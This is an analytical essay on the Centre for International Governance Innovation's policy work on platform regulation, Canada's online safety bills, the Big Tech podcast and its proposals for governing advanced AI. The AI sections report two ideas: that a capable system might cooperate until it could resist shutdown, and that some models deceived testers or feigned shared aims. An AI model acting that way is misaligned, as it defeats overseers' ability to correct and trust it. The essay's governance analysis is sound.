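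Fay saw the same combination of size, secrecy and light regulation in platforms, and proposed a Digital Stability Board that would follow the same three stages. The board might, for example, identify a risk that recommendation systems were promoting false claims about voting. A working group of regulators, companies and civil society would draft a standard for what platforms must disclose about those systems. National authorities would adopt the standard, adapting it to local values, and the board would monitor their progress.

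In 2019 Fay wanted the International Grand Committee to launch the board. He made the case in *Global tech could be regulated like global banks*, published in The Irish Times during the week of the Dublin meeting. In *The role of international policymaking and cooperation*, a statement to a United Nations trade meeting, Fay (2020) again proposed the committee as the board's political base. He argued that the board would give a voice to the roughly six billion people outside the United States, the European Union and China.

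A year later he turned to the G20. Fay and Medhora (2021), in *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies*, gave the proposed board five tasks: coordinating standards and policies, monitoring how countries and platforms applied them, assessing risks, testing new forms of regulation, and passing its work on to other organizations. The board would need access to platforms' data and algorithms to assess risks. Fay and Medhora expected companies to resist, but pointed out that regulators already have comparable access to banks and drug makers. The change of sponsor made sense because legislators can question executives but cannot commit their governments to a new institution, whereas the G20's leaders had already created one.

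The brief also linked the board to the "digital Bretton Woods" that Medhora and Owen had called for in 2020, a phrase that recalls Balsillie's speech at the IMF. The comparison overstates what the board would have delivered. The original conference created institutions with treaties and money to lend, while Fay's board would have had neither and would have relied on persuasion and peer review.

Fay and Medhora argued that existing institutions were too busy and too specialized to do the job, and that leaving it to them would keep reform piecemeal. Their argument is reasonable, but the comparison with banks suits some of the board's tasks better than others. Regulators can measure a bank's capital, and nearly all governments want to avoid a banking collapse. But the board's proposed mandate also included social media content and electoral integrity. Regulators have no comparable measure of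 harmful speech, and some governments count criticism of themselves as harmful. China never attended the Grand Committee but belongs to the G20, so moving the proposal to the G20 brought in a government with very different views on how to regulate political speech.

Fay and Medhora wanted the board to start with technical standards for areas such as data quality, security and interoperability, where this problem is smaller. Even there, the board would have relied on national regulators to act. Canada, for example, had no regulator for harmful content on social media in 2021, and in December 2026 it was still debating whether to create one.

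### The case for a looser network

Members of the Global Platform Governance Network, which CIGI ran with Reset, met to compare their work, which required no new mandate from world leaders. The Social Science Research Council's *Global Platform Governance Network Meeting* (2021) advertised an invitation-only session in February 2021 on how governments could respond to false information. The network also had a group on research, which tried to harmonize members' projects. According to IT for Change's *Global Platform Governance Network*, one of the group's speakers was Chris Beall, who had founded the Digital Citizen Initiative at Canadian Heritage, the federal culture department, before joining CIGI.

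The network's main product was CIGI's report *Transparency Recommendations for Regulatory Regimes of Digital Platforms*. According to *Transparency is the best first step towards better digital governance*, a Brookings article by the report's rapporteur, it came out in March 2022 and drew on discussions among government officials in 2021. The report called transparency "low-hanging fruit" because countries might agree on what companies should disclose even when they disagreed about removing harmful but legal posts. Disclosure would help users understand decisions about their posts and help regulators find out whether their rules worked.

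According to the report, rules on content would probably remain national, but countries could eventually harmonize their transparency rules. It suggested that regulators begin by meeting regularly and sharing experience. Competition authorities already did this through the International Competition Network, which mostly exchanges ideas. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision goes further and sets common standards that its members apply at home. A network can begin with discussion and take on more as trust grows, whereas Fay's board needed political agreement at the start. But nobody has to act on a network's recommendations, a weakness Fay and Medhora had noticed in the old Financial Stability Forum.

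Networks have fared better so far. The Digital Stability Board is still only a proposal. The Grand Committee had planned further meetings in Washington and Brussels, but the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy now describes it in the past tense. Regulators have formed groups such as the Global Online Safety Regulators Network. Media Rights Agenda's *Global Forum of Networks, UNESCO Launch Pretoria Proposition for Action* reports that it was one of several networks that endorsed a set of proposals with UNESCO. *Collaborative Oversight*, an essay on the website of Canada's broadcasting regulator, reports that forums bringing together a country's different digital regulators have spread since Britain started one in 2020. These forums come close to the joined-up policy Owen wanted, but that does not show that CIGI inspired them.

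### Canada's two attempts at a law

CIGI's authors were more directly involved in Canadian lawmaking. In 2022 the federal government set up an advisory group on online safety, with twelve paid experts and two co-chairs, Pierre Trudel and Emily Laidlaw (Government of Canada (2022)). Owen and Tworek took part in its nine workshops. The group's advice led to Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, which the government introduced in February 2024. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

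In March 2026 the government reconvened the group, again with Owen and Tworek, to advise on newer problems such as AI chatbots (Government of Canada, 2026). The move followed a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to the Royal Society of Canada, the perpetrator had reportedly used ChatGPT. On June 10 the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. According to Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act*, the bill covers the same seven kinds of harmful content as its predecessor, including content that incites violence, foments hatred or induces a child to self-harm.

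According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, social media services would have to make two kinds of content inaccessible: material that sexually victimizes children, and intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. They would also have to reduce the risk that users see other content the law covers. Chatbot services would have to reduce the risk of harmful answers and have emergency measures for users in crisis. Every regulated service would publish a digital safety plan, and a new Digital Safety Commission would audit compliance and penalize companies that broke the rules. The government also intends to set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, though the Commission could exempt services with sufficient safeguards for children.

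The published safety plans are close to what the network's transparency report recommended, and the Commission is the kind of domestic regulator that Fay's board would have needed. The bill draws less on the idea of social media councils. The Commission would take complaints about the two kinds of content that services must block, but the government's summary describes no independent appeal for a user whose lawful post a platform has removed.

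It is hard to say how much of this came from CIGI. Owen and Tworek sat on the advisory group as university professors, alongside experts on child protection, extremism and law. Owen had also published many of his 2019 proposals a year earlier, in a report with Ed Greenspon for the Public Policy Forum, another Canadian think tank. He later contributed to *How to Make Online Platforms More Transparent and Accountable to Canadian Users* (Anderson, Chun and colleagues, 2022), a further set of recommendations for the Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression. CIGI gave these ideas an international audience, but they reached the Canadian government through several channels.

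By early December 2026 the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year. The age limit has divided people who otherwise want regulation. Young people were among those asking for a stronger bill in October (Griffin (2026), in *‘Waiting too long’*), while some advocacy groups warned that age checks could harm vulnerable communities (LeBrun (2026), in *Mark Carney’s Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users*). As written, the bill could bring the age limit into effect before the Commission is ready to grant exemptions. In *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, a post on a Canadian media policy blog, howardalaw (2026) reports that Laidlaw advised the committee to delay the limit until the Commission is ready. howardalaw also warns that a blanket ban could fail in court on free-expression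 grounds, as one did in France.

The other dispute is about hate speech. Conservative members want the bill to use the stricter definition found in criminal law. The bill requires platforms only to address hate speech in their safety plans, not to remove it, and they could do that by no longer recommending it to other users. Owen defended this approach before the committee by asking whether he had a constitutional right "to receive amplified information". His distinction between speaking and having a platform promote what one says is useful, but it does not address the critics' worry that companies facing multimillion-dollar fines will delete whatever looks doubtful. Docquir made the same complaint about the German law in 2019.

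## The Big Tech podcast and the move to AI governance

CIGI's authors wrote for legislators and regulators, and the podcast *Big Tech* covered many of the same subjects for a general audience. CIGI started it in 2019 with The Logic, a Canadian news site that covers the innovation economy. Taylor Owen first hosted with David Skok, The Logic's editor-in-chief, and later alone. It ran for four seasons, until spring 2022. CIGI's *Big Tech* page describes it as a series of in-depth conversations about how new technologies were changing democracy, the economy and society.

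In May 2024 the same feed became *Machines Like Us*, which Owen hosts for The Globe and Mail, a national newspaper. The old episodes now appear under the newspaper's name. The show's description lists robot friends, gene editing and brain implants as topics and does not mention CIGI. The multimedia menu on CIGI's *Publications* page lists a different podcast, *Policy Prompt*. CIGI therefore does not seem to have kept a role in Owen's show.

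### What the guests argued

Many of Owen's guests thought technology companies had too much power, but they disagreed about why. Matt Stoller, an American writer on antitrust, and Cory Doctorow, a novelist and activist, both blamed monopoly. Doctorow came on the podcast to argue against the idea of "surveillance capitalism", the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term for a business that records people's behaviour to predict and influence it. He thinks Zuboff believes too much of what the companies tell their advertisers, and that the companies are far better at shutting out competitors than at changing people's minds.

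This disagreement matters for CIGI's research. If Dan Ciuriak is right that data produces giant companies, regulators could break up a dominant company and see another take its place. If Stoller and Doctorow are right, stricter competition law could keep markets open. Ciuriak's figures fit Stoller and Doctorow's explanation a little better because of when concentration rose.

Nanjala Nyabola, a political analyst and CIGI fellow, spoke to Owen in 2022 about whether countries could govern the internet together without agreeing on one set of rules. She suggested treating the internet as a public good, like water. Kenya, Uganda and the United States run their water systems differently, but they agree that people need water to live. Governments could likewise agree on which features of the internet to protect, and each could protect them in its own way. This is close to the looser cooperation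 that Blayne Haggart preferred to a global code. The comparison with water works well for internet access but less well for content, because governments agree on what clean water is but not on what harmful speech is.

Jeff Doctor, who is Cayuga from Six Nations of the Grand River Territory and works for an Indigenous-owned technology company, said that governments trying to protect personal data paid little attention to Indigenous data sovereignty. This is the ability of each nation and community to govern its own data and benefit from it. CIGI's economists had complained that Canada was giving its data away to richer countries, and Doctor's point implies that Indigenous nations could make the same complaint about Canada.

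The podcast also covered hurried decisions by platforms. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Owen interviewed Ben Scott, the executive director of Reset, which ran the Global Platform Governance Network with CIGI. Large platforms had dropped a long-held position and changed their algorithms to limit disinformation. Other technology companies were leaving Russia in solidarity with Ukraine, which risked cutting Russians off from outside news when many did not know there was a war.

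Two guests dealt directly with artificial intelligence, and both were concerned with what companies were already doing. Joanna Bryson, who studies the ethics of technology, wanted the law to treat AI as a product made by a company. She wanted its makers to have to show due diligence, for example by recording how they built and tested a system, and to be held responsible for damage if they had been careless. Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, talked about the harm involved in making AI, including poorly paid work and damage to the environment.

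But AI was not yet the podcast's main subject. It comes up once in the descriptions of the last twelve episodes, in a passage about smart watches that might predict a heart attack. Owen gave more time to cryptocurrency and to "Web3", a proposed version of the internet built on similar technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. The podcast had been better at explaining established technologies than at spotting new ones. One guest, the writer Nicholas Carr, gave a good reason to spot them early. He said people had dismissed Twitter as a place to describe breakfast, and so had missed their chance to influence social media before it became entrenched.

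### A treaty for advanced AI

CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative applies that reasoning to systems that do not exist yet. Its main proposal, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), calls for governments to agree on a treaty before they face an emergency. A framework convention fixes shared aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later protocols, as the United Nations climate convention does. This one would aim to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks, and give all countries a say in decisions that a few companies now make.

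The first protocol would deal with public safety. Cass-Beggs and colleagues concentrate on two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse could mean a terrorist group using AI to design a new pathogen or disable power grids. Loss of control is possible because developers are building agents that pursue goals with little supervision, and no known method reliably gives a system the goals its makers intended. Whatever its goal, a system would be more likely to achieve it if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. A capable enough system might therefore cooperate until it could resist. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that the timing and likelihood of such events are highly uncertain, but that the worst ones could kill millions or even billions of people.

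Under the protocol, the rules for a system would depend on its estimated risk:

| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No common international restrictions |
| Two | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until better safeguards exist |

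Five bodies would run this system. A scientific commission would assess risks, and a council of governments would decide how much risk to accept. An agency would set standards and check that countries complied, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. The fifth body, the joint laboratory, would have sole charge of the third tier, an arrangement intended to stop companies and countries from cutting corners to beat each other.

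To illustrate how the tiers might work with invented numbers, suppose the council decides that a company may develop a system under licence only if the chance of a global catastrophe is below one in 10,000 a year. Scientists' estimates of that chance for a proposed system range from one in a million to one in a thousand. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to rely on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates, so the regulators would use one in a thousand and refuse the licence. The company could try again if better tests brought the highest estimate below the limit, so it would have a reason to fund research on testing.

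The difficulty is deciding which estimates are reasonable, because the most pessimistic one the commission accepts will settle the matter. The authors mention nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be less than one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate this chance partly from how often pumps and valves have failed. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and the authors admit that methods of assessing the risk are still at an early stage.

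Time is another problem. Countries signed the climate convention in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol, its first with binding emissions targets, did not take effect until 2005. Cass-Beggs and colleagues thought dangerous systems might arrive within a few years, so they suggested negotiating the safety protocol immediately and letting a core group of countries adopt it first. Every country would eventually have to join, because developers could otherwise move to one that had not. Cass-Beggs and colleagues took some hope from the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union recognized serious risks from AI, though it did not require anyone to stop developing AI.

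Bryson's idea of due diligence would fit easily into the second tier, where licensing could include safety tests by outsiders. The protocol goes much further than she did, since it would forbid some systems no matter how careful their makers were. Crawford's concerns hardly appear. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe risks ranging from misdiagnosis by medical software to an uncontrolled superintelligence. They include job losses from AI, but not the working conditions of the people who help make it or the energy it uses.

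### How much came from the earlier work?

CIGI's research on data and platforms plausibly prepared it for AI. Owen called in 2019 for countries to work together on AI standards, and listed algorithmic accountability among the policies that needed the closest international collaboration. Robert Fay's Digital Stability Board would have done for digital technology much of what the proposed commission and agency would do for AI. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also worry that most of the profits from AI will go to whoever controls the best systems, much as Jim Balsillie complained about intangibles. They thank Paul Samson, CIGI's president, for substantive contributions.

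But the people came from elsewhere. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who directs the initiative, led strategic foresight at the OECD from 2016 to 2022, according to the OECD's *Duncan Cass-Beggs* page. Before that he did similar work for the Canadian government. Foresight means working out several possible futures so that governments can prepare for them. The OECD (2023) published notes from a closed workshop on future risks from AI that he attended as head of its foresight unit. The workshop was part of a larger OECD project on existential risks, so he was working on the subject before he took it up at CIGI.

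The 2024 paper's bibliography lists more than 60 works, none of them published by CIGI. It includes research on frontier AI, with two reports from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to human survival. Even Fay and Medhora's 2021 brief on the Digital Stability Board does not appear. The omission does not prove that none of the paper's authors had read Fay and Medhora's work, but they evidently did not need it to make their case.

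The platform essays and the 2024 paper also address different dangers. In the essays, companies harm people by using the power they already have, and governments know whom to regulate. The 2024 paper describes privacy, bias and misinformation as familiar risks and deals mostly with disasters that have not happened. Some of these could begin with a small group of criminals or with the AI system itself.

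Another CIGI paper from the same year does follow from the earlier research. In *AI Innovation Concentration and the Governance Challenge*, Lippoldt (2024) looked at where the leading AI companies were based. He used expert lists to identify AI firms among the world's 2,500 biggest corporate spenders on research and among start-ups worth more than US$1 billion. These firms came from 11 countries, and most were American. The result is only a rough guide, since the source data on big spenders omitted Amazon. It also measures concentration among countries rather than the market share of each company.

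Lippoldt cited Susan Ariel Aaronson on the data that developers scrape from the web, and Ciuriak on small countries that must import AI shaped by others. Lippoldt treated data as a main input to AI and asked for rules to protect personal data and copyright while letting developers use data responsibly. He also wanted the G20 to create or choose an international body to coordinate AI regulation, and mentioned Fay and Medhora's board as a precedent. Fay, who ran CIGI's work on the digital economy until February 2024, commented on the paper, which came out two months later.

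CIGI therefore has two lines of work on AI, and only Lippoldt's clearly grew out of its research on data and platforms. Their recommendations sometimes differ. Lippoldt worried mainly that inconsistent rules would slow the spread of useful AI to smaller countries, and he saw open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, as a way for small companies to enter the market. A later CIGI report, *AI, innovation and the public good*, looked at open-source AI and at ways to rely less on the dominant companies, according to APO's *Centre for International Governance Innovation* page. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, however, suggest banning the open release of models that could cause widespread harm. The same model might give a small country both its best chance to compete and its worst security problem. Lippoldt acknowledged the danger, but neither he nor Cass-Beggs and colleagues explain how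 to weigh it against the benefits.

The older research has had more influence on how CIGI's authors think about chatbots. Owen and Heidi Tworek advised the Canadian government on chatbots, and Bill C-34 covers both chatbots and social networks. A chatbot is a service with a known owner and millions of users, so rules written for platforms can be extended to it. Those rules are less useful for a dangerous system that its developer has not released.

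### Planning for 2030

CIGI's current strategic plan runs from 2025 to 2030. Three of the 14 programmes and projects on its website have AI in their titles: the Global AI Risks Initiative, one on military AI, and one on AI and prosperity. None is named for platform governance or data governance, though one, Supporting Safer Digital Spaces, covers some of the same topics.

The initiative also brought its concerns to Canadian officials. In *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI*, Cass-Beggs urged the country to set up a new AI institute, with a counterpart inside government, in time for its 2025 G7 presidency. On March 26, 2025, CIGI and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people from government, research and industry, including security and intelligence officials. Cass-Beggs and da Mota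 reported the results in *AI National Security Scenarios*, published in 2026.

The organizers built their scenarios for 2030 by asking how fast AI would improve, whether people could control it, and how many companies or governments would have the most advanced systems. They allowed five answers to the first question, two to the second and three to the third, then chose five of the 30 possible combinations. In one scenario, AI stalls at roughly its current level. In another, it becomes so widely used that society could not easily cope if it failed. In the third, two or more rivals each control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. In the fourth, a single country or company has the only superintelligence, and in the fifth, nobody can control a superintelligence.

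Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose extreme scenarios because governments had neglected them, and did not claim that they were the most likely futures. They included a controllable superintelligence because some companies were hoping for one, though they thought it very unlikely within a few years. They argued that even a five percent chance of such a system within five years would justify planning for it. This is a good argument for making plans, but a weaker one for costly restrictions, which are hard to justify without some idea of how likely each danger is.

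Their recommendations build on the 2024 proposal. They say nobody should build a superintelligence, or an AI that matches people at most mental tasks, until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. They also say countries that want such an agreement should start preparing it even if the leading AI powers refuse. By 2026 they could also cite cases in which researchers had caught some existing systems deceiving their testers or pretending to share their developers' aims. This evidence makes loss of control less hypothetical than it was when Bryson and Crawford spoke to Owen.

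The discussions showed how hard an agreement would be. The group that imagined China with the only superintelligence could not name any benefits, and some of its members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several participants feared an American superintelligence less because they regarded the United States as an ally. The group that discussed sole American control thought a rival might launch a nuclear strike before the American lead grew too large. Any effective treaty would need both China and the United States, and the participants were advising a third, fairly small country.

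One participant noticed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest people controlled a superintelligence. Stoller and Doctorow had a similar objection to concentrated power in technology. But the report also recommends limiting the spread of systems that could help attackers, and the 2024 paper proposes putting the most powerful permitted systems in a single laboratory. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have the council authorize the laboratory's work, and they suggest a separate protocol on concentrations of power. How well this worked would depend on whether the council could stop its most powerful members from taking over the laboratory.

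Canada has been moving in a different direction. Parliament was considering a general AI bill when Lippoldt wrote, but it died in January 2025. That September the government appointed Owen to a task force that had about a month to advise on a new national AI strategy. The strategy, released on June 4, 2026, presents AI as a source of growth and, as Marijan notes, recognizes that Canada depends on foreign technology infrastructure. In November, David Lametti, Canada's representative to the United Nations and a former justice minister, explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* that Canada had given up on one comprehensive law and wanted its own computing capacity, narrower laws and coalitions on particular issues. This approach is closer to Balsillie's 2018 warning about depending on other countries' assets than to a global treaty on superintelligence.
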